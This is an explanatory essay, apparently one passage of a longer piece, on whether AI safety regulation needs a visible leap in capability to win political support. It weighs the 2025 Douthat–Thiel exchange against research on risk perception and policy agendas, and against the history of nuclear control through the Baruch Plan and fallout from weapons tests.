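# Does AI safety regulation need a burst of visible progress before it can win political support?

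## What is the disagreement, and what would count as evidence?

AI safety regulation is the rules governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It overlaps with privacy, copyright and discrimination law, but it mainly covers the risk of large-scale damage, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, attacking computer networks, or escaping the control of the people who run it. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some rules only require companies to publish information, while the most ambitious proposals would halt development or place it under an international authority.

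Observers disagree about whether AI must make a startling advance before safety regulation can win political support. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat argued that it must, because people do not act against a danger they cannot see. The investor Peter Thiel argued that fear of technology is already strong and has been blocking new inventions for decades. They were speaking on an episode of Douthat's podcast, *Interesting Times*, whose transcript the newspaper published on 26 June 2025. Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, and he opposes most regulation of AI.

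### The exchange of 26 June 2025

Thiel came to the subject through his long-held thesis that technology outside computing has barely advanced for half a century. Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, reports that Thiel blamed this stagnation on anxiety about growth, which led to risk aversion and regulatory barriers from the 1970s on. Thiel then extended this account into a prediction about how someone could take over the world. In a passage quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, he said that "you talk about Armageddon nonstop" and talk the same way about existential risk, a danger that could destroy humanity or ruin its future for good. According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, the fears he had in mind included environmental disaster, AI and nuclear weapons.

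Thiel argued that fear would lead to a world state because people's "default political solution" for such risks is "one-world governance". His friend and fellow investor Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, singles out this remark as a clue to the whole theory. In The Daily Beast's *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’*, Thiel is quoted as saying that a mad scientist might have frightened an earlier age into submission, but that the demand to stop science has "political resonance" today. He therefore thought the climate activist Greta Thunberg a likelier model for the world's ruler.

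Douthat partly agreed. He could imagine a terrified world handing power to someone who promised peace and regulation, but he could not see how the world would get there from where it stood in mid-2025. He doubted that safety from AI, or even from climate change, could rally people everywhere unless change accelerated and people came to fear total catastrophe. He also raised the practical difficulty that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could not know what was happening everywhere, and a ruler who wanted to know more would need AI or something like it.

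Thiel replied that environmentalism was already powerful, particularly in Europe, though he did not go so far as to claim that it could create a one-world totalitarian state. Douthat answered that living with stagnation is different from living under such a state, and that the fear would not grow that far without "some burst of technological progress" akin to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He suggested that the ruler in Thiel's story might well want to keep the tools Palantir was building, and said he was interested in how a world comes to accept "permanent authoritarian rule".

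Thiel then argued that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in practice regulates medicines for the whole world, because other countries defer to it, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same influence over reactors. In this sense, he argued, the world had already submitted to safety for fifty years, before AI had done anything alarming.

Some of Thiel's examples support him better than others. Environmentalism is the strongest, since the movement grew largely in response to slow damage from familiar industries. The nuclear example partly supports Douthat, because by Thiel's own account the fear that later stopped nuclear power began with the bomb, a highly visible burst of progress. The two agencies can refuse permission for a drug or a reactor, but that is far less power than a world government would have.

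### The religious argument and its secular core

Thiel made his case in terms of the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy opposes Christ and comes to power before the end of the world. His central text is 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns of people who proclaim "peace and safety". RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, which summarises an analysis by David Gibson of Fordham University, reports that Thiel treats the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. On this reading, the Antichrist poses as a protector. USC Dornsife adds that Thiel seems to mean a global, technological and authoritarian system more than a single person.

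*EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously), breaks Thiel's argument into the premises that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Thiel's political claim does not depend on the theology. He thinks fear of technological catastrophe is already strong enough to produce lasting control over technology, perhaps even a world state. Douthat thinks this fear will be too weak to do so until the technology visibly speeds up.

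Thiel has since developed the argument. In four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He counted Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two writers on the dangers of AI, among that figure's "legionnaires". He also offered a new kind of evidence, that governments had spent decades assembling tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and had made it hard for anyone to hide money. If that is right, worldwide control could develop gradually, without a sudden event to prompt it. But one of the measures he named was the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in response to great fear rather than a technological leap.

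An essay in the religious magazine *First Things* followed in November 2025, and lectures in Paris and Rome in early 2026. In a second *First Things* essay, in July 2026, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe portrayed the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who builds harmonised regulatory regimes and cites existential risk to justify them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this description fits everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's companies, and that it closes the debate, because nobody can discuss audit design in good faith with someone they consider a servant of the Antichrist. Thiel's business interest is a reason to check his historical account against cases he did not pick, though it does not make that account wrong.

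At the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2026, Thiel argued that Pope Leo XIV's call for international oversight of AI would slow only the American side of the race with China, as Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. He was objecting to the effects of regulation, which leaves open whether it can win support. In Nashville that autumn he spoke more directly about public opinion. "Many people know that AI is politically unpopular", he said, and he accused Barack Obama and the pope of exploiting the fact. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, quotes him from recordings obtained by Politico. By then AI had been advancing quickly for more than a year since the interview, so its unpopularity in late 2026 fits Douthat's view at least as well as Thiel's.

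### Douthat's two premises

Douthat gave two reasons why a burst of progress has to come first, and each could be right or wrong independently of the other. The first is that progress makes a danger concrete, and so frightening, to people who would otherwise dismiss it. The second is that progress gives a government the tools to watch and control everybody.

The point about tools matters only for regulation that requires extensive monitoring. A law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans needs only a few officials to read them, but a worldwide ban on training powerful models needs a way to find violators. Thiel may have moved towards Douthat on this point. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a column on the Nashville lectures, reads him as imagining a ruler who first offers protection through immense technological power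 and only later turns against further progress. The column then asks why anyone who owed his power to machines would stop improving them, which is a fair question for both men.

The point about fear applies more widely, but it is also limited, because Douthat was asking what could serve as a universal rallying cry, and many rules never have one. Officials, scientists and companies often write rules without a mass movement behind them, which is called elite-led rule-making. A regime is politically viable if a government can enact it and it lasts, and broad public support is only one way to achieve that. Douthat may therefore be right about permanent authoritarian rule but wrong about an audit law.

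### A ladder of regimes

The question therefore has no single answer that covers all regulation. A safety-driven regime is any set of binding rules whose stated purpose is to prevent serious harm from a technology. Such regimes differ enormously in what they demand, so it helps to rank them from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What the rule requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish their safety plans or report accidents | A duty to report serious AI failures |
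| Audit | Outsiders inspect the work and can see what the company sees | Independent monitors inside AI laboratories |
| Licence | Nobody may sell or operate the product without approval | The FDA's approval of new drugs |
| Moratorium | Work stops, for a fixed time or until some condition holds | A pause on training more capable models |
| Worldwide control | One authority sets limits everywhere and enforces them | The one-world state that Thiel fears |

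Real proposals often span more than one rung. In November 2026 California unveiled a package that combined independent monitors in AI laboratories with emergency shutdowns, which go beyond an audit but fall well short of a general moratorium. In the same week Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would set a minimum standard for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both.

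Stronger regulations generally cost the industry more and need more enforcement, so they probably need more political support too. A burst of progress could therefore be necessary for a moratorium but not for a disclosure law. Thiel worries that weaker measures lead to stronger ones, because activists who win treaties and common standards leave behind institutions that a later ruler can use. But a modest audit law may instead satisfy enough people that demand for stronger measures fades.

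### Four possible triggers

Douthat's phrase, a burst of progress, here means a rise in what a technology can do that is fast and visible enough for people outside the field to notice. It is easy to confuse such a rise with other events that may also push governments to act.

Wide deployment is one such event. A technology can enter millions of homes and workplaces without becoming more capable, and people then form opinions about it from daily contact. A disaster is another, and it can come from a technology that has not changed in fifty years. A warning shot, which is a limited AI failure that reveals a larger danger in advance, is a mild kind of disaster. Experts can also raise an alarm before the public has seen anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham notes that Sam Altman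 of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

Several triggers often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the reaction. Los Alamos is a poor model here because the public learned what the atomic bomb could do on the same day it learned what the bomb had done to a city. Something similar may be true of AI in late 2026. Hashim and colleagues trace a surge of alarm to a report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's own development work. Such an acceleration is a leap in capability, but most people could know of it only because a company had told them.

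People may also oppose AI because of how it is deployed. *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico*, a *Financial Times* column published in Spanish by Gestión, reports that two days after the Democrats won the US midterm elections that November, OpenAI promised to pay all the local energy and infrastructure costs of its data centres. One company's promise proves little, but it looks like a response to voters who dislike energy bills and data-centre construction. Douthat was talking about people who fear the end of the world, and a poll that finds AI unpopular does not by itself show that people have that fear.

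### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

A trigger can be necessary, sufficient or helpful. It is *necessary* if the result cannot happen without it. For example, the United States cannot ratify a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A trigger is *sufficient* if it brings about the result by itself, even if something else could too. The death of a US president is enough to make the vice president president, and so is a resignation. A trigger is *helpful* if it makes the result more likely. A popular governor's endorsement helps a candidate, who might still lose with it or win without it.

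Douthat claimed that a burst of progress is necessary. To refute him, Thiel needs one clear case of a comparable regime that arose and lasted without one. Whether a case succeeds depends mostly on what counts as comparable, since Douthat had permanent authoritarian rule in mind and Thiel answered with a drug regulator. A burst followed by no regulation would not refute Douthat's claim. It would be evidence against the idea that faster AI will produce regulation by itself, which he did not propose. Whether bursts are merely helpful is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing how often rules follow a burst with how often they arise without one, and there are too few historical cases for more than a rough judgement.

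Five questions apply to every historical case: was there a visible breakthrough, was there a disaster, what rule followed and on which rung of the ladder, how soon did it come, and did it last? A rule that arrived with neither a breakthrough nor a disaster is the strongest evidence against Douthat. A rule that followed a disaster with an old technology shows that progress was not needed in that case, but it doesn't refute his broader point that people must be properly afraid. A long delay weakens any inference, because a great deal else happens between an invention and a law passed thirty years later. A law that a legislature strips of its main provisions two years after passing it meets only half of the definition of political viability.

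The choice of cases can also mislead. Thiel's examples are agencies that exist, and anyone who looks only at existing regimes will miss the campaigns that failed because nothing dramatic happened to help them. Those failures would be evidence for Douthat, but they leave fewer traces. No case directly tests Douthat's strongest claim, because no permanent world government of the kind the two men discussed has ever existed. The historical record can show whether more demanding regimes depend more on a burst of progress, but any conclusion about worldwide control has to be extrapolated from that.

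## Why might people need to see change before they act on a danger?

Douthat assumes that people dismiss a danger until something makes it concrete. Psychologists have tested similar ideas since the 1970s, mostly on pollution, nuclear power and natural disasters. Political scientists have studied the next step, in which legislatures take up some problems and not others. Most of this research supports Douthat's view that vivid signs of danger play a large role, but it offers much less support for the idea that the sign has to be an advance in technology.

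### How people judge a risk

Experts tend to rank hazards by how many people they are likely to kill. Other people use different criteria, and the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence on these in *Perception of risk* (1987). He mapped 81 hazards by how people had rated them on 15 characteristics, such as whether the harm is delayed and whether those at risk can control it. Grouping the characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together produced two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable, such as nuclear fallout or a nerve gas accident. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new or its harm is hard to detect, as with genetic engineering at the time. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

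These findings help Thiel's case. Genetic engineering had not been known to kill anyone, yet it scored high on unfamiliarity, so a technology can look frightening before it has done any harm. An AI system that might escape human control would probably score high on both factors. But the volunteers rated hazards that a researcher had asked them about, and someone who rates a hazard as dreadful on a questionnaire may not think about it again for a long time.

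Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why the public worried so much less about climate change than climate scientists did. She argued that worry makes people take precautions, and that personal experience makes them worry more readily than statistics do.

Weber's evidence comes partly from experiments with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 cards paid $10 and 5 paid nothing, so the two decks were worth the same on average. One group sampled cards until they felt they knew both decks, and only 24% chose the safe $9. Another group saw charts of the exact odds, and 72% chose it. Her explanation is that people who learn from experience keep a running impression in which recent draws count most. They therefore give a rare loss too little weight when it hasn't come up lately, which is usually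 the case, and too much weight just after it has.

The description made people more cautious in this experiment, so the result does not show that descriptions leave people unmoved. In Weber's example of childhood vaccination, parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure may also refuse the vaccine, while doctors who have watched thousands of uneventful vaccinations recommend it. Rare events cannot explain the whole difference between the experiment's groups. When the choice was between a sure dollar and an even chance of $2, 58% of those who sampled the cards took the dollar, compared with 24% of those who saw the charts.

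The cards do suggest that uneventful experience reassures people. When Weber wrote, most people's experience of climate change had been uneventful, and they heard it described as gradual, statistical change decades away, which arouses little dread. If the same is true of AI, someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without harm is in the same position as the doctors. Wide deployment could then make people less afraid of a catastrophe, even while it gives them other reasons to dislike the technology.

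Worry also has limits once people feel it. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers rated their concerns before and after reading a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, though nothing political had changed. She also found that people who take one step against a risk often stop there. Farmers worried about global warming changed their irrigation, insured their prices, or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. If voters behave like this, Thiel has less reason to worry that modest AI laws will lead to stronger ones. But the evidence concerns individuals making their own decisions, and a legislature has staff and committees whose job is to keep working on a problem.

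### What voters reward

If people respond mainly to harm they have felt, politicians have a reason to wait for a disaster before acting. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give them that reason. They matched federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for nearly every U.S. county. Their results depended on changes in spending within each county over time, after removing whatever affected the whole country in a given year.

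Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no effect on the vote that they could detect, though they estimated that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Adding the savings from later cycles, with deductions for interest and for wear on the projects, brought the total to about $15. That is an average over the projects the government had chosen, and additional projects would probably save less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government nonetheless spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

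Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief only when it went to individuals as direct payments. Spending on clearing debris or repairing public property won the party no extra votes, although it too followed a visible disaster. Some of what looks like short-sightedness may therefore be gratitude for a payment, which an AI safety law would not provide whether it came before or after an accident.

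Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults which kind of spending the government should put first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents still preferred prevention after considering arguments for the other side. Ballot measures to fund prevention were also as likely to pass as measures on other subjects. They suggest that prevention may earn politicians few votes because voters seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news.

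A lack of information may do more than a lack of experience to keep people from supporting preparation for a danger. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on research in *Political Behavior* which found that opposition to preparedness came from a lack of information about its advantages, not from a lack of experience with disasters. This is a problem for Douthat's argument, because information can spread without a dramatic event.

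The two sets of findings are compatible if we separate opinion from salience, which is how much an issue influences people when they vote or act. Voters consider prevention directly when they answer a survey question or vote on a ballot measure about it, but in a presidential election they have to weigh it against every other issue, and most will not have it in mind. Polls about AI likewise record opinions that may never affect a vote.

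A disaster can draw attention to a known danger, even among people it did not affect. In January 2005 experts called the neglected levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The following year 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. Healy and Malhotra present this as a case of Katrina making the danger more salient.

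They also found that the effect faded. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the levees, with completion due in 1978, but the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

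### How a problem reaches the agenda

A legislature can deal with only a few problems at a time, so public concern competes for its attention. The political scientist John Kingdon studied that competition in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by interviewing people in and around the US government. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anybody wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. Kingdon called the moment when the streams meet a policy window. Major change becomes likely when an advocate with a proposal ready pushes it through before the window closes.

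In Kingdon's account, a crisis can open a window for new policy, but so can a new president, troubling routine statistics, or an expiring law that Congress has to renew. This implies that rules can pass without an alarming event beforehand, and that a burst of progress could lead to no new rules if nobody had a workable bill ready when it happened.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the public and officials learn of it at practically the same time. The last condition matters because a company or agency that finds out first can prepare its own version of events. Birkland found that similar shocks had very different effects on Congress. After oil spills, environmental groups came to hearings to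 demand new rules, but no comparable public movement responded to hurricanes. A focusing event may therefore change little unless organised people are there to make use of it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies barely change for long periods and then change abruptly. During the stable periods, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists controls the subject, and a favourable public image protects them from interference. Critics gain influence by changing that image and by taking the matter to a different court, committee or level of government. Each success attracts more critics, so change accelerates. American nuclear power was one of their main cases.

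In later work Jones and Baumgartner found the same pattern in the US federal budget, where most annual changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate ones are rarer than a bell curve would suggest. They argue that governments ignore warnings until the pressure becomes too great, and then overcorrect. On this theory the event just before a reform may be small, and observers will remember it as the cause even though most of the pressure built up over years of ignored warnings.

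Public attention to a danger can fade as suddenly as it arrives. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that begins with experts and activists alarmed about a problem the public has not noticed. Dramatic events then bring public alarm and confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. As people learn what a solution would cost them, they become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another problem. Downs observed that conditions are often worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards, so the timing of alarm is a poor guide to the size of the danger. But agencies and programmes founded during the alarmed phase often survive it, so a brief panic can produce lasting regulation if a law passes before people lose interest.

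### Who pays for a rule and who gains

Whether a rule needs public alarm to pass depends partly on who bears its costs. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether the costs and the benefits each fall on a small group or are spread across the population. Safety rules usually impose heavy costs on a few companies and give everyone else a small benefit. The companies therefore have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while no single citizen gains enough to make fighting back worthwhile. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a rule normally passes only when a skilled advocate rouses the public, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis.

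Car safety is the standard example. In 1965, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the design of American cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966. The public push came from General Motors' misconduct towards Nader, not from a sudden increase in how powerful or deadly cars were.

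A public push is less necessary when costs and benefits are distributed differently. Companies may want a rule because it keeps out smaller competitors or replaces fifty state laws with one federal law. Wilson called this client politics, since the regulated industry is in effect the agency's client. If the harm falls on a group that is already organised, such as a trade union or an industry, that group can lobby against the companies without waiting for the public to become concerned. When the costs are spread thinly, as with a testing laboratory funded by general taxation, nobody has much reason to fight the proposal.

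Wilson's scheme helps explain why stricter AI rules should need more alarm to pass. A large developer may welcome a duty to publish its safety plans if its rivals have to do the same. But a few very rich companies would oppose a moratorium, while the people it protected would never know which disaster they had avoided.

### How fear can spread without new evidence

The mechanisms so far mostly favour Douthat, or at least the view that something has to happen before people act. But *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how fear can grow even when very little new has happened. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic, and repetition makes examples easier to recall. People who hear a danger discussed therefore find it more plausible and discuss it themselves, which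 makes it more plausible to the next person.

Fear of a danger can spread in a cascade for two reasons. Some people know little about the subject and sensibly adopt the beliefs of those who seem to know more. Others hide their doubts, or profess a fear they do not feel, to win approval. Activists, companies and officials can deliberately start a cascade by drawing attention to a well-chosen case. Kuran and Sunstein did not think this was always bad, since a campaign can overcome public apathy about a long-neglected problem.

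A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows why it can be hard to predict whether people will speak out about a danger. Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will speak out once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody speaks first, which prompts the next, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person speaks and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical and face the same danger, but an observer would think the first was terrified and the second was indifferent.

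Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is one of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases. A chemical company had buried waste in an abandoned canal there in the 1940s and early 1950s, and families later settled around it. In the late 1970s chemicals seeped into basements, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door with a petition to close the local school. Reporters took up the story. In August 1978 the state declared an emergency and moved out the families nearest the canal, which gave neighbours further away an official reason to be afraid. In May 1980 a small government study reported chromosome damage among residents, though it lacked a proper control group. President Jimmy Carter declared another emergency within days, and hundreds more families were able to leave. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law, which lets the government make polluters pay to clean up old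 waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein list the episode among costly errors. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) follows them, noting that officials who monitored the leaks found them too small to damage health. People still dispute how much harm the waste did, but the chemicals in the basements were real, so the fear did not come from repetition alone. The case still supports Thiel, because a lasting federal law followed even though the waste was decades old and no technology had advanced. It is weaker support for his larger thesis, since requiring waste to be cleaned up is far less drastic than stopping an industry.

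Kuran and Sunstein wrote that cascades are "generally triggered by a salient event", though the event can be minor. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) began from the puzzle that risks which experts consider small often cause great public concern. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) offers part of an answer. When the cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water was described vividly, people would pay no more to remove a risk than to remove one a tenth as large. Even a description can frighten people if it is vivid enough, and they then give little weight to the odds.

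### A danger that people have heard about but not felt

The theories make different predictions about a danger that everyone has heard described but few have experienced. Catastrophic AI risk was roughly such a danger when Douthat and Thiel spoke.

| Source | What to expect before anyone feels the harm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic | People call it frightening if it sounds catastrophic and new | A change in how controllable or familiar it seems |
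| Weber | Little worry, and less with each uneventful year | Harm close to home, or a very concrete picture of it |
| Healy and Malhotra | No votes for politicians who prepare | A disaster salient enough to make prevention matter |
| Gilens and colleagues | Majority support for prevention when a pollster asks | News about which politicians prepared |
| Kingdon | Proposals wait for an opening | A crisis, an election or a troubling statistic |
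| Birkland | Little movement in Congress | A sudden harmful event, with organised groups ready to use it |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Stability while pressure builds | A new public image and a new place to fight |
| Downs | Alarm among experts only | Dramatic events, whose effect soon fades |
| Wilson | Cheap or welcome rules pass, costly ones stall | A scandal or crisis in the hands of a capable advocate |
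| Kuran and Sunstein | Indifference or sudden mass fear, depending on small details | A salient event, perhaps a minor one, and repetition |

Most of these accounts require something vivid to happen before costly rules can pass, but none requires it to be technological progress. A flood, a scandal or seepage in a basement would be enough. A burst of progress might even be one of the weaker signals. A new AI model normally hurts nobody on the day it is released, so its release fits Birkland's definition only if it reveals the possibility of a much greater harm. If millions of people then use the model safely, Weber's findings suggest that they will worry less.

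Progress should work better as a signal when it makes a technology seem harder to control, or when it gives people a striking demonstration to tell one another about. It may also work indirectly, by making accidents more likely or more serious. In that case Douthat would be right that acceleration comes before regulation, but the accident itself would persuade people, and an older system that failed badly enough could persuade them too.

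## Did the atomic bomb bring a safety regime, and how soon?

Douthat's nuclear example is Los Alamos, and Thiel's is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The public learned of the bomb in August 1945, and the commission opened nearly thirty years later, in January 1975.

### The plan for international control

Some physicists wanted to control the bomb before anyone had built one. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Neither agreed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

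The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the scientists an audience. About thirty of them went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby. In March 1946 their new federation published *One World or None*, a book of essays by Bohr, Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan. The book sold more than 100,000 copies. The scientists used fear deliberately because they believed only international control could prevent an arms race.

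That same month a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a detailed plan, most of it drafted by Oppenheimer. The committee thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from turning a power programme into a weapons programme. It therefore proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Governments could still run power reactors, using fuel that the agency had treated to make it useless for weapons. Such treatment later proved impossible. The agency would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The plan called for worldwide control, the top rung of the ladder, but over only one industry.

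President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch introduced it on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan harsher by demanding swift and certain punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start, while the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process.

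Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body, followed in 1957.

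Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs, partly to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. Better drafting could not have changed the fact that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to attack.

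The bomb changed what governments were willing to discuss. No other weapon in the 1940s prompted such a radical proposal from governments. But Zaidi and Dafoe also credit the war that had just ended, the founding of the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists. A sudden advance in AI might come without any of these, and without the destruction of two cities to show what the technology can do.

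### What Americans thought of the bomb

Polls from these years can support conflicting arguments. According to Gallup's *Timeline Of Polling History*, 54% of Americans in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, wanted the United Nations strengthened "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S." That would have made the UN something close to a world government.

Support was much lower when pollsters asked about the bomb itself. In September 1945 surveys cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon work it out. The following month, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bomb, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, which could have enforced such an agreement.

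Eberhart (1947) reported on longer interviews held in August 1946, shortly after the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. About 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, and almost nobody doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of those who were not worried said this was because the bomb was no threat to the country. Most said that they were busy, that they could do nothing about it, or that it was the government's job.

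The people Eberhart describes overwhelmingly opposed giving the bomb to the United Nations. A third of the public could not say what the organisation was for, and most of those who knew what it was took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. The bomb was a spectacular technological advance, and it made nearly everyone aware of a danger without making most of them anxious about it. This is a problem for Douthat's claim that progress makes a danger frightening. Still, only Americans had the bomb then, and Eberhart expected a threatening incident to cause a strong public reaction.

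Hopes for international cooperation faded quickly. The Otago Daily Times' *Little Appreciation* (1946) reported in July on a poll in which only 26% of Americans were satisfied with what the United Nations had achieved and 49% were dissatisfied. According to a 1947 magazine article summarised by Old Magazine Articles, almost nobody expected Russia to cooperate within a year of Japan's surrender, and 65% expected the United States to be in another war within 25 years. Fear of such a war could lead people away from international control. Several generals and newspaper columnists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted to threaten it with war.

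Congress moved much faster at home, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, less than a year after the war ended. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly over reactors and bomb material, so a private company could not own a reactor even with a licence. This shows that a burst of progress can bring strict control within a year. But Congress was chiefly trying to protect a military secret rather than ensure safety, and news of Soviet spies that February had strengthened the case for secrecy.

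### Fallout and the test ban

The first major treaty to limit nuclear weapons owed much to an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, roughly a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

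The United States had already made the technical leap sixteen months before Bravo, when it exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, with much less public reaction. Secrecy explains part of the difference, but Bravo also had victims whom newspapers could name.

Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test. One of its components, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth for scientists to test. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born between 1951 and 1954. The committee eventually collected about 300,000 teeth, and the survey connected a danger nobody could see or feel to something parents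 had at home.

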